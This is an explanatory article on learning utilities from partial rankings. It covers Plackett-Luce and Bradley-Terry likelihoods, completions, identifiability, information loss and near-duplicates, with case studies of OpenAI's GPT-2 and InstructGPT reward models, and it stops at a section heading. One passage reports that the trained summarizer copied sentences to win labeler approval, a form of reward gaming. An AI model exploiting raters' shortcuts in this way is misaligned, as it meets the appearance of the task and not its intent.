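# Learning Utilities from Partial Rankings

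## What a partial ranking says about utilities

Learning utilities from partial rankings is a problem in statistics and machine learning. The aim is to estimate how much people value a set of options when their answers put only some of those options in order. An option can be anything a person can rank, such as a school, a film, an election candidate or an answer written by a language model. Its utility is a number that represents how much people value it. Nobody can observe utilities directly, so researchers infer them from choices and rankings. Economists use the results to predict what people will buy or how they will travel. AI developers use them to train reward models, which assign utilities to answers or actions as a signal for further training. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists preferences as one of three kinds of evidence from which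 a reward model can learn, alongside expert demonstrations and specified goals.

Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018) point out in *Modelling rankings in R* that rankings of long lists are rarely complete. In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, Zhao and Xia (2019) describe four friends choosing among four restaurants. One friend ranks all four, another names a top two, another ranks three and has no idea about the fourth, and the last knows only three and just picks a favourite among them. Each reply is evidence about the same four utilities but requires a different calculation.

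Suppose a person reads four answers to a question, A, B, C and D, and says only "A is best, then B". The four answers are the choice set, the options the person saw and could have ranked. The reply is a top-k ranking with k equal to 2, because it orders the best two answers and places C and D below them without ordering those. To learn anything about utilities from this reply, we need to know how probable it is for any given set of utilities.

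### From utilities to a ranking

A random utility model supplies that probability. *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2012) describes a version in which each option receives a random score, equal to its utility plus noise, and the person ranks the options by score. *Discrete Choice Modeling* (Betancourt, 2026) gives several reasons for the noise: questions that elicit preferences poorly, preferences that vary, and factors nobody can measure. Noise also makes the size of a utility gap measurable. Without it, a person would always rank A above B, whether A was slightly better or far better. Noise makes two options swap places more often the closer their utilities are, so the size of the gap can be inferred from the frequency of swaps.

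The most widely used random utility model is the Plackett-Luce model, named after R. Duncan Luce, who published its central axiom in 1959, and R. L. Plackett, who derived the ranking formula in 1975. It assumes that the noise on each option is independent and follows the standard Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). If option A has utility u(A) and weight w(A) = exp(u(A)), and its score is u(A) plus Gumbel noise, then exp(−score) follows an exponential distribution with rate w(A). This is the distribution of the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random, w(A) times per hour on average. A higher score means a shorter wait, so ranking four answers by score is the same as starting four such alarms together and recording the order in which they first ring.

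The chance that A rings first is A's share of the total rate:

P(A first) = w(A) / [w(A) + w(B) + w(C) + w(D)]

Exponential waiting times have no memory: the time that has already passed changes nothing about how long the remaining alarms will take. Once A has rung, B, C and D are in the same position as if someone had just started them, and

P(B next) = w(B) / [w(B) + w(C) + w(D)]

The probability of "A is best, then B" is the product of these two fractions. Multiplying by the fraction for each later choice until one option remains gives the probability of a full ranking. *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) defines the model through the waiting times and then restates it as this series of choices.

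*PLMIX* (2016), which describes a software package for partially ranked data, compares the process to drawing from an urn without replacement. With weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, the urn holds four balls marked A, three marked B, two marked C and one marked D. After each draw, you write down the ball's letter and remove all the balls with that letter before drawing again. Economists call the same formula the exploded logit. The blog post *Survey Statistics* (2026) illustrates the name with a voter's ranking of three candidates, which explodes into two separate choices, one from all three candidates and one from the remaining two.

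For two options the series has one step, and the formula becomes

P(A over B) = w(A) / [w(A) + w(B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))]

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo studied in the 1920s and R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. The model depends only on the difference between the two utilities.

The case for Gumbel noise is its mathematical convenience. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) lists its merits as the lack of memory and a density whose logarithm is concave, which makes the fitting well behaved. Normally distributed noise is at least as plausible a model of human judgement, but it does not let the probability of a ranking be written as a product of simple fractions.

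### Summing over completions

A completion, or linear extension, of a partial ranking is a full ranking consistent with it. "A is best, then B" has two completions, ABCD and ABDC. One of these is the person's full ranking, but the reply is consistent with both, so its probability is the sum of their probabilities. In general, the likelihood of a partial ranking is the sum of the probabilities of all its completions.

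For a top-k ranking, the sum simplifies to a product of k fractions. Suppose A, B, C and D have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, and somebody ranks A first and B second. The full ranking ABCD has probability 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3, and ABDC has probability 4/10 × 3/6 × 1/3. The last factors add up to one, because either C or D must come next, so the sum is 4/10 × 3/6 = 0.2. The same simplification works for any number of options below the top k, because the probabilities of all their possible orders add up to one.

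The sum also simplifies when a person fully ranks a subset of the options. Suppose the person never saw D and ranked the others A, B, C. D could take any of four places in a completion, and the probabilities are 0.133 for ABCD, 0.067 for ABDC, 0.040 for ADBC and 0.027 for DABC, which add up to 0.267. Leaving D out gives the same number with a much shorter calculation, 4/9 × 3/5, because the other three alarms ring in the same order whether or not D's alarm is in the room. *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model* (2020) states the identity for subsets of any size.

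Other partial orders can be much harder. Khetan and Oh use an example with six items in which item 6 lies below items 4 and 5, item 5 lies below item 3, and items 3 and 4 both lie below items 1 and 2. Item 4 can go anywhere relative to items 3 and 5, and items 1 and 2 can go in either order, which leaves six completions out of 720 possible rankings. Their probabilities are easy to add by hand, but the number of terms can grow about as fast as the factorial of the number of items, and Khetan and Oh conclude that exact maximum likelihood is impractical in the worst case.

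Better algorithms speed up the calculation of a partial ranking's likelihood, but only up to a point. If all utilities are equal, every full ranking of n options has probability 1/n!, and the likelihood of a partial ranking is its number of completions divided by n!. Any method that computed the likelihood quickly for every partial order would therefore also count completions quickly. Brightwell and Winkler proved in 1991 that this counting problem is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems in the class #P. *Counting linear extensions of restricted posets* (Dittmer and Pak, 2018) proves that it remains #P-complete even for partial orders of height two, where no option lies both below one option and above another. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (2026) describes the classical exact method, which removes each option that could come first, counts the completions of what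 is left, and stores the result for every subset. The work can grow in proportion to n × 2ⁿ. For 20 options that is about 21 million steps, compared with 2.4 billion billion if every ranking were listed. The same recursion adds up Plackett-Luce probabilities if one multiplies by the choice probability at each step. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) puts the practical limit for exact counting at about 40 options. Faster methods exist for options sorted into ordered groups, as with star ratings.

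Summing over completions depends on an assumption about why the ranking is partial. In Zhao and Xia's model, a person first forms a full ranking and then reports part of it, such as the top two or a favourite among three. The probability of each form of answer does not depend on the ranking, so the form carries no information about utilities and the analyst can ignore it when fitting them. The assumption fails when people leave options off because they dislike them, as they may on a school choice list.

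### One set of utilities, six answers

The table gives six possible answers about options A, B, C and D, which have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. Their utilities are the natural logarithms of these weights (1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0). The completions column gives the number of full rankings of the four options that agree with each answer.

| Answer | Completions | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
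| Full order A, B, C, D | 1 | 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 | 0.133 |
| A, then B, with C and D lower | 2 | 4/10 × 3/6 | 0.200 |
| A is the favourite of the four | 6 | 4/10 | 0.400 |
| A and B as a group above C and D | 4 | 4/10 × 3/6 + 3/10 × 4/7 | 0.371 |
| A over B, with C and D not shown | 12 | 4/7 | 0.571 |
| Order A, B, C, with D not shown | 4 | 4/9 × 3/5 | 0.267 |

Zhao and Xia get the same probability of 0.2 for a top two in a similar case with weights of 0.1 to 0.4. The results match because multiplying every weight by ten changes none of the fractions.

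The second and fifth rows look identical in a spreadsheet that stores only the letters "A, B", but their probabilities are 0.200 and 0.571. If the person saw C and D and placed them lower, the weights of C and D belong in the denominators, because A and B were chosen over them. If the person never saw C and D, those weights drop out. An analyst without a record of the choice set cannot tell which formula applies.

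In the fourth row, the person saw all four answers and put A and B at the top without ranking one above the other. A and B both beat C and D, so C and D stay in the denominators. Either A or B could come first, so the calculation adds the probability of "B, then A" to the 0.200 for "A, then B", which gives 0.371.

Adding the probabilities of the two orders assumes that the person ranks one option higher but did not report it. Turner and colleagues contrast this with treating the tie as a real outcome, like a drawn football match, that needs its own probability. Li and colleagues describe a third possibility, that the person finds the two options incomparable, so there is no hidden order to recover. All three readings fit the same grouped answer, so the answer alone cannot show which is right. Summing over completions is the default. It is easiest to defend when people had little time or only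 a coarse scale, and hardest when the options differ in kind.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

In the six answers, the odds of A against B are 4 to 3 whenever the person picks one option from a set that contains both, whether the set also contains C and D, only D, or neither. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. Luce's axiom states the same property, and the Plackett-Luce formula follows from it if one treats a ranking as a series of independent choices.

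Betancourt shows that under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the choice probabilities for the full set determine those for every subset, so an analyst can pool answers from people who saw different options. But the property can be wrong, as Betancourt illustrates with a standard example from transport research. Suppose commuters split evenly between driving and a blue bus, and the bus company then adds a second bus, identical except for its red paint. Common sense suggests that half still drive and the bus riders divide between the two buses. Under the property, however, the odds of car against blue bus stay at one to one, and since the two buses are equally attractive, the share who drive falls from half to a third, with each bus also getting a third.

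The same problem can arise with the four answers. If a close paraphrase of B is added, also with weight 3, the formula lowers A's chance of being the favourite from 4/10 to 4/13. But if readers regard the two versions as one answer, A's chance should stay at 4/10. The model therefore fits sets with near-duplicates poorly, and its predictions understate the popularity of the option without a duplicate.

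A weaker assumption is largely enough to handle options a person never saw. Suppose someone ranks A, B and C, either by considering only those three or by ranking A, B, C and D and then removing D. Li and colleagues call preferences context-independent if both methods give every ranking the same probability, and they point out that this requires less than Luce's axiom. Any random utility model has this property as long as the scores do not change with the choice set, because removing D's score does not change the order of the others. Models with normally distributed noise therefore have it too, although they do not keep the odds of choosing A over B fixed when other options are added or removed.

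Some models fail even the weaker test. *Bayesian inference for partial orders from random linear extensions* (2022), which studies the order of names in twelfth-century royal documents, gives a small example. Three people, 1, 2 and 3, appear in a list, and the only rule is that 2 must precede 3. If the three permitted orders (123, 213 and 231) are equally likely, person 1 precedes person 2 with probability 1/3. Without person 3 in the list, the probability is 1/2. With data of this kind, unlike under Plackett-Luce, it matters whether somebody ranked a short list or shortened a long one.

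### Fitting utilities to many answers

So far we have calculated the probability of an answer from given utilities. Estimation instead infers the utilities from the observed answers. The likelihood is the probability of those answers as a function of the utilities, and maximum likelihood picks the utilities that make it largest. Suppose 1,000 people each name a favourite among the four answers, and 400 choose A, 300 B, 200 C and 100 D. The likelihood is largest when the model's choice probabilities equal these shares, so the estimated weights are in the ratio 4:3:2:1.

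With longer rankings there is usually no such shortcut, and a computer searches for the maximum. It works with the logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product of fractions into a sum. Each choice within a ranking contributes

u(chosen option) − log [sum of exp(u) over all options still available]

Hajek and colleagues note that the total is concave, so a search cannot get stuck at a false peak. According to Khetan and Oh, this is also true for general partial orders, so the difficulty there comes from the number of terms, not the shape of the function.

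The slope of the log-likelihood shows what a single answer does to the estimates. At each stage, the utility of the chosen option feels an upward push of one minus the probability it had of being chosen. Every other available option feels a downward push equal to its own probability. For "A, then B", A gains 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. B loses 0.3 at the first stage and gains 0.5 at the second. C and D lose at both. Starting from the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, the six answers give these pushes:

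| Answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full order A, B, C, D | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.20 | −0.60 |
| A, then B, with C and D lower | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.53 | −0.27 |
| A is the favourite of the four | +0.60 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| A and B as a group above C and D | +0.34 | +0.43 | −0.51 | −0.26 |
| A over B, with C and D not shown | +0.43 | −0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Order A, B, C, with D not shown | +0.56 | +0.07 | −0.62 | 0 |

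A partial ranking raises the estimated utilities of options in the top group, lowers those of options the person saw but ranked lower, and leaves those of options the person never saw unchanged. A and B are both in the top group, but B's estimate rises more because its place there was less expected.

In the second row, C's utility falls twice as far as D's, although the reply doesn't include a ranking between them. C started with the higher utility, so its absence from the top two counts more heavily against it. In the full order, C falls by only 0.20 because the person also places it above D. That correction is missing from a top-two reply and has to come from other people, who include C in their top two more often than D.

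A single answer is never enough to estimate the utilities. The likelihood of "A, then B" is 0.2 at weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, 0.74 at weights 100, 10, 1 and 1, and 0.97 at 10,000, 100, 1 and 1. It keeps rising as the gaps widen, so no finite utilities maximise it. Larger data sets have the same problem if some option always wins or always loses. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) encounters it when fitting the Plackett-Luce model to an AI system's product recommendations, and adds a ridge penalty, a deduction that grows with the square of the utilities and keeps them finite. Turner and colleagues' software instead adds a few invented comparisons with a hypothetical extra item, which pulls all the estimates slightly towards each other. Neither remedy is necessary when the wins and losses form a strongly connected network, meaning that a chain of wins leads from every option to every other.

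An estimator is consistent if its estimate approaches the true utilities as the number of answers grows without limit. Maximum likelihood is consistent under the Plackett-Luce model when the model is correct and the comparisons link the options well enough, though researchers are still studying the exact conditions. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves consistency for a version in which utilities depend partly on many measured features of the options, as long as only a few of those features matter.

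Using the wrong denominators can make an analyst's estimates inconsistent. Suppose many people see all four answers and report their top two, and the analyst enters each report as if only those two options had been shown. The report "A, then B" has probability 0.200 and "B, then A" has 0.171, so the estimated odds of A over B are 7 to 6 instead of 4 to 3. For A over D, they are 3 to 2 instead of 4 to 1. As the data grow, the estimated gap in utility between A and D converges to 0.41 instead of the true 1.39. This mistake is easy to make. When Turner and colleagues compared software for the Plackett-Luce model, most packages could handle either rankings of subsets or top-k rankings, but not both.

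### What no ranking can fix

Some facts about utilities cannot be learned even with unlimited data and the right formula. A model is identifiable if different parameters always produce different distributions of answers. Zhao and Xia observe that no estimator can be consistent without identifiability, because two different sets of parameters could produce the same distribution.

Rankings cannot identify the zero point of utility. Adding 5 to the utility of every option multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels in every fraction. This is also why each row of pushes in the table above adds up to zero, apart from rounding. Researchers therefore set the zero point by convention. Hajek and colleagues make the utilities sum to zero, which turns 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0 into 0.59, 0.30, −0.10 and −0.79. The rankings would be the same whether all four answers were excellent or useless,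 so the negative utilities of C and D do not mean that those answers are bad. Economists often give the value zero to an outside option such as buying nothing. If people can actually choose the outside option, the sign of any other option's utility shows whether they value it more or less than the outside option.

The unit of utility is equally arbitrary, because the noise sets it. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* writes the choice probabilities with a scale parameter that multiplies every utility and grows as the noise shrinks. The best option always wins as the noise vanishes, and all options become equally likely to win as it grows without limit. Only the product of scale and utility affects the answers, so analysts usually fix the scale at 1. Suppose two groups value A, B, C and D identically, but the second answers more carelessly, with twice the noise. If the first group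 favours A over D by 4 to 1, an estimated utility gap of 1.39, the second favours A by only 2 to 1, a gap of 0.69. An analyst who sees only the rankings cannot tell whether the second group cares less about the difference or answers less carefully.

Hajek and colleagues point out that if nobody compares options in one set with options in another, there is no basis for measuring one set against the other, and each has its own zero point. Training data for reward models usually has this form, because people rank answers to the same prompt. *MoPLEx* (2026), for example, applies the Plackett-Luce model to the candidate responses to one prompt at a time. Adding one constant to the rewards of all answers to one prompt, and a different constant to those for another, does not change the likelihood of the rankings. So if an answer about tax law has a reward of 2.0 and a poem has a reward of 1.0, this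 is not evidence that people valued the tax answer more.

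## Picking the best of four texts (OpenAI, 2019)

An early data set of this kind came from OpenAI. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried to improve the language model GPT-2 on four tasks that only people could judge. Two tasks were to continue a passage from a book, one in a positive and happy tone and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts and news articles.

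For each passage, post or article, a labeler hired through the company Scale AI read four candidate texts and picked the best. The data recorded only which text won, not the order of the other three. This is winner-only feedback, a top-k ranking with k equal to 1. OpenAI showed four texts instead of two because the labeler had to read the prompt anyway, and showing more texts spread that reading time over more candidates.

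Ziegler and colleagues had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, which can carry more information per label. But good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model's texts changed. When most scores were 7s and 8s, a careless labeler could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Choosing the best text avoids these problems, but it doesn't record how much better that text was than the others.

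### The likelihood of a winner

The reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt x and a text y and returns a number r(x, y). Training adjusts the network to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all the labels:

loss = −log [ exp(r(x, chosen text)) / sum of exp(r(x, y)) over the four texts ]

The paper's printed formula omits the minus sign, which is needed because the loss is minimised. The fraction inside the logarithm is the softmax function, which turns any set of numbers into probabilities. It is also the Plackett-Luce probability that the chosen text comes first, with the reward as the utility. Minimising the loss is therefore maximum likelihood estimation from answers that name only the best text.

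Each label raises the winner's reward and lowers the losers' rewards, and the model's current estimates alone determine how far each loser falls.

Ziegler and colleagues set the zero point and unit of the rewards by shifting and rescaling them to have mean 0 and variance 1 over texts from the original GPT-2.

OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to write texts that the reward model scored higher. A penalty for moving too far from the original GPT-2 kept the texts coherent and similar to those the labelers had judged.

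### What the choices taught the model

Labelers preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 choices to those of the original GPT-2 88% of the time for positive tone and 86% of the time for description. Training on 20,000 choices did not clearly improve the results. Labelers also preferred the trained model 77% of the time to a version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had trained to write text that an automatic classifier of product reviews would rate as positive.

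Summarization took more data and worked less well. After training on 60,000 choices, the model wrote summaries that labelers preferred to the original GPT-2's for 96% of Reddit posts and 91% of news articles. Labelers even preferred them to the human-written summaries in the dataset, for 96% of posts and 84% of articles. But they preferred a copy of the text's first three sentences to the model's summary for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

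The trained model was mostly copying too. Ziegler and colleagues report that it copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. They call such models "smart copiers" because the models skipped greetings and other preamble. OpenAI instructed labelers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. Ziegler and colleagues also suspect that some labelers looked for copying to check summaries quickly. A fuller ranking would not have solved this problem, because a reward model estimates the utilities behind the labelers' choices, and those differed from what OpenAI wanted.

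The choices were also noisy. When two of the paper's authors labeled the same set of four texts, they picked the same winner about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. According to the main text, the authors agreed with the hired labelers 38% of the time on positive tone and 46% on Reddit summaries. The appendix instead gives those two figures for agreement between labelers, and 44% and 38% for agreement between an author and a labeler. In both versions, the labelers did better than chance but were much less consistent than the authors.

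These agreement rates affect the size of the utilities that a reward model learns. Suppose one text in each set is better than three equally good others. Two people with the same choice probabilities will agree 60% of the time if each picks the best text with probability 0.76, which implies a utility gap of about 2.3. At 38% agreement, the probability is 0.56 and the gap is 1.35. The estimated gap could differ this much even for the same texts, because noisier choices shrink it. This calculation is only a rough guide, since real agreement rates also depend on how similar the texts are and whether people want the same things.

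### What the order of the losers would add

Fisher information can measure how much information OpenAI lost by not asking for the order of the other three texts. It measures how precisely we can estimate the utilities from an observation, and doubling it halves the variance of a good estimate in large samples. For the Plackett-Luce model, we can calculate it by squaring the push that an answer gives to each option's utility, adding the squares, and averaging over all the answers the person might give.

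Take a choice among s options with equal utilities. The winner's push is 1 − 1/s, and each of the s − 1 losers gets −1/s. The total is

(1 − 1/s)² + (s − 1)/s² = 1 − 1/s

A full ranking is a series of such choices, first from s options, then from s − 1, and so on down to two. The pushes at each stage average to zero regardless of the earlier choices, so the cross-terms vanish and the total information is the sum of the information from each stage.

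| Answer | Calculation | Total Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Winner of four | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| Top two of four | 3/4 + 2/3 | 1.417 |
| Full ranking of four | 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 | 1.917 |
| Winner of nine | 8/9 | 0.889 |
| Full ranking of nine | 8/9 + 7/8 + … + 1/2 | 6.171 |

Picking the best of four texts gives 39% as much information as ranking all four. OpenAI's 60,000 choices therefore gave about as much information as 23,500 full rankings. The comparison assumes that people order the losers as carefully as they pick the winner, so it may overstate the information in a full ranking.

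The table also shows why longer lists add so little when people report only the winner. A winner carries at most 1 unit of information, twice as much as a pair, however many options it beats. Aadirupa Saha and Aditya Gopalan found the same limit for learners that choose which options to show next. In *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018), they prove that finding a near-best option from winners takes the same order of answers for sets of any size as for pairs. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) extends this result to ranking all the options. If people instead report the best m options in order, the number of answers needed falls by a factor of m.

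The case for four texts is stronger once the amount of reading is counted. OpenAI cut Reddit posts to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and limited summaries to 75. At full length, comparing two summaries means reading 650 tokens for 0.5 units of information, or 0.77 units per thousand tokens. Picking the best of four gives 0.94 units per thousand tokens, the best of five gives 0.91, and the best of nine gives 0.76. Four is best by this rough measure, which leaves out the time spent judging. But a labeler who has read four summaries could also rank them all without reading more, and a full ranking would give 2.40 units per thousand tokens.

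Developers still use the winner-only formula. *STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a language model's own probabilities, without a separate reward model, to teach the model to follow instructions with many requirements. Each example sets one good response against three flawed ones, which an AI system wrote by following altered instructions. The first altered instruction leaves out half of the subjective requirements, the second leaves out all of them, and the third reverses them. With three flawed responses instead of one, the share of prompts on which a 7-billion-parameter model met every requirement rose from 34.0% to 38.4% on IFBench, a test of instruction following. Each figure comes from a single training run. A response that ignores half the requirements is presumably better than one that ignores them all, but the formula ignores this order.

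### Options that rarely win

The totals in the table assume equal utilities. For options A, B, C and D with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, the winner alone carries 0.70 units of information and a full ranking carries 1.71, nearly the same ratio as with equal utilities. But recording only the winner loses a much larger share of the information about some options than about others. If the other utilities are known, a full ranking carries 1.8 times as much information about A as the winner alone does, and four times as much about D. The difference is larger for D because it wins only one choice in ten, and when it loses, the choice of winner doesn't show whether D came second or last.

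Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, work out what this means for recovering the whole order. In their setting, people see the same list of options again and again, and each reply is either a full ranking or just the winner. The aim is a ranking that, with high probability, puts two options in the wrong order only if their utilities differ by less than a chosen tolerance e. The number of replies needed in the worst case grows in proportion to

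V/e² for full rankings, and V/(Pmin × e²) for winners,

where V is an upper bound on the variance of the noise and Pmin is the probability that the least successful option wins. Alovisetti and colleagues give a method that achieves each rate and prove that no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

Both formulas contain V/e² because noisier replies and finer distinctions require more data. To see where Pmin comes from, suppose texts A, B, C and D have weights 100, 100, 2 and 1, and we want to know whether C is better than D. Each of 1,000 full rankings compares C with D, and C ranks higher in about 667 of them. In 1,000 winner-only replies, C wins about ten times and D about five, and the other 985 replies contain almost no evidence about which of the two is better. Pmin is 1/203 here, so the formula implies that winner-only feedback needs roughly 200 times as many replies.

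When Alovisetti and colleagues have full rankings, they count how often each option ranks above each other one. When they have only winners, they count wins and stop once they know every option's share to within a small fraction of that share, which takes many replies if an option wins only once in 200. Neither method requires the exact shape of the noise, as long as the logarithm of its density is concave. The normal and Gumbel distributions qualify, so the problem isn't limited to Plackett-Luce. It is still an open question how the number of replies needed changes for answers in between, such as a top two.

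Saha and Gopalan's earlier result for ranking n options from winners looks much better. The number of replies grows in proportion to n/e² × log(n/d), where d is the accepted probability of failure, and does not depend on Pmin. Alovisetti and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the two results measure errors. Saha and Gopalan scale the weights so that the best option has weight 1, and accept any swap between options whose weights differ by less than e. In the example, C and D then have weights of 0.02 and 0.01, so a tolerance of 0.05 allows either order, even though their utilities differ by 0.69. Saha and Gopalan's learner can also choose which options to show, so it can compare weak options without a strong one present.

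The choice between these measures depends on the purpose. Error in the weights is a sensible measure for picking the best of several drafts, because it doesn't matter which of two hopeless drafts is worse. Error in the utilities matters more if the reward model has to tell a poor text from a terrible one. OpenAI's case differs from both theories because labelers kept seeing new texts and the network generalized across prompts. But the same imbalance affects its training. The downward push on a losing text's score equals the text's estimated chance of winning, so the score hardly moves if the model already rates the text far below the rest.

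### Duplicates in the choice set

Near-duplicates, like the red and blue buses, also distort the utilities that the winner-only formula learns, which is a more serious objection to it. Suppose A and B are equally good and we add a copy of A. If B keeps its half of the wins, A and its copy get a quarter each, and the softmax formula can match these shares only by giving B twice the weight of A, a utility gap of 0.69.

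Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, show that duplicates can even reverse a majority preference. In their example, 60% of people prefer one kind of text, 40% prefer another, and nobody cares which text of a given kind they get. If a choice set has two texts of the popular kind and one of the other, each popular text wins 30% of the time and the unpopular one wins 40%, so the fitted reward is higher for the less popular kind. With one text of each kind, the shares are 60% and 40%, and the fitted reward ranks the two kinds correctly.

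Xu and colleagues then tested the effect on a reward model. They used a single question, whether the physicist Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the labelers, with instructions to favour a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When trained on sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, the model fell below 50% and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The simulated labelers still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but those wins were split among three answers, so each won about 23% of the time, against 30% for the GPT-3.5 answer.

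This experiment used one prompt, simulated labelers and a deliberately lopsided mix, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is. Xu and colleagues also prove a more general condition. Suppose a language model writes all the texts in a choice set and the reward model gives every text of one kind the same score. The fit favours the unpopular kind if the average share of popular texts, among sets that contain both kinds, is larger than the share of people who prefer them. For example, if the model writes the popular kind 80% of the time, popular texts make up an average of 66% of mixed sets of four, so the fit favours the unpopular kind even when 60% of people prefer the popular one. In pairs with one text of each kind, the share is always 50%, so any majority is enough for the fit to favour the popular kind.

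The condition is relevant to OpenAI's data because each set of four texts usually came from a single model, and Ziegler and colleagues mention that pairs of similar texts played a large role in training. They did not test whether the similarity distorted the rewards. Their human evaluations show no sign of a reversal for tone or description, but a smaller distortion would be hard to see in those results.

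The softmax formula is correct if the noise comes from slips of attention that affect each text separately. A copy of A then gives A's content a second chance to be picked, and B's share of the wins falls from one half to a third. If people instead disagree because their tastes differ, each person values A and its copy equally, so B keeps half the wins. Both kinds of noise probably affect labelers who skim four similar summaries.

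There is also a mathematical argument for the softmax formula. *Pairwise Choice Markov Chains* (2016) describes a result by Yellott, who imagined a choice between coffee, tea and milk. If a waiter offers ten identical cups of each drink instead of one, the share of people who choose coffee should not change. Among models with independent noise and at least three options, only those with Gumbel noise always satisfy this condition. Softmax therefore handles duplicates correctly when every option has the same number of copies, but not when some have more copies than others. Replacing the Gumbel noise with another independent distribution would not fix this.

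*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) restates Luce's theorem, which implies that any model that keeps the odds between two options fixed across choice sets must keep the same formula. The remedy therefore has to let similar options share noise, so that the odds can vary with the choice set. *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) describes the usual solution in transport research, a nested model in which a traveller first chooses between car and bus and then between buses. This works well when the groups are obvious. For texts, somebody would first have to decide which ones count as versions of the same answer.

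Showing only two texts at a time removes the worst of the problem, but not all of it. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies reward models trained on pairs. If all the labelers share the same utilities, the standard fit approaches the true rewards as the data grow, with or without near-duplicates. If their utilities differ, no single set of rewards fits all the comparisons, and the standard fit is a compromise that depends on how often each option beats the others in the data set. Adding near-copies of one answer gives comparisons with that answer more influence and shifts the compromise. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble many others, and prove that near-copies then have little effect on the rewards.

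The order of the losers would also help to detect duplicates. In the example with A, its copy and B, half the people would rank both versions of A above B and half would rank both below it. Counting every pair in these rankings correctly gives a tie between A and B. Winner-only data cannot give this tie, even if each reply is split into separate wins over each loser, because B beats A in half of the replies and A beats B in only a quarter. B therefore comes out ahead by two to one.

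## Ranking four to nine answers and splitting the ranking into pairs (InstructGPT, 2022)

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows users' instructions, it did collect the order of the answers below the best one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers to judge answers to prompts that came mostly from its customers. For each prompt, a labeler saw between four and nine answers, rated each one from 1 to 7, and then ranked them all from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged labelers to give answers of similar quality the same rank.

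A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. With 33,207 training prompts, OpenAI had between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties. It trained the reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula instead of fitting the Plackett-Luce model to whole rankings. Splitting a ranking into the pairwise comparisons it implies and treating them as separate data is called rank-breaking.

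### The loss, the overfitting and the ties

With r(x, y) again standing for the reward of answer y to prompt x, the loss for one ranking of K answers is

loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × sum over all pairs of log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, better answer) − r(x, worse answer))))]

The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley-Terry probability that the better answer wins. The factor in front, one over the number of pairs, gives every prompt the same total weight whether the labeler ranked four answers or nine.

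OpenAI first shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one data set. After a single pass through it, the reward model had overfitted, meaning it had adapted to the training examples in ways that did not carry over to new ones. Each answer in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so shuffling can cause eight separate updates on the same answer. OpenAI then put all the pairs from a prompt into a single update, along with those from 63 other prompts. The overfitting stopped, and the model became much better at predicting preferences it had not been trained on. Training also took less computation, because the network processed each answer only once.

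Ouyang and colleagues dropped tied pairs from training. This is harmless if labelers declare ties at random, but it exaggerates differences if they declare ties when two answers seem close, because the dropped ties are evidence that the utility gap is small. Suppose answer A has twice the weight of answer B, which is a utility gap of 0.69, so A should win 67% of comparisons. If a labeler declares a tie whenever the two noisy scores are within 0.5 of each other, 22% of comparisons are ties. A wins 70% of the rest, which implies a gap of 0.86.

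The reward model correctly predicted 70% of the choices made by labelers who had supplied none of its training data. Labelers who had supplied training data agreed with each other 73% of the time. Labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, which was trained by reinforcement learning with this reward model, to GPT-3's answers in 85% of comparisons. Training on rankings split into pairs can therefore work well, although these results do not isolate the effect of splitting.

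### Why the pairs are not independent

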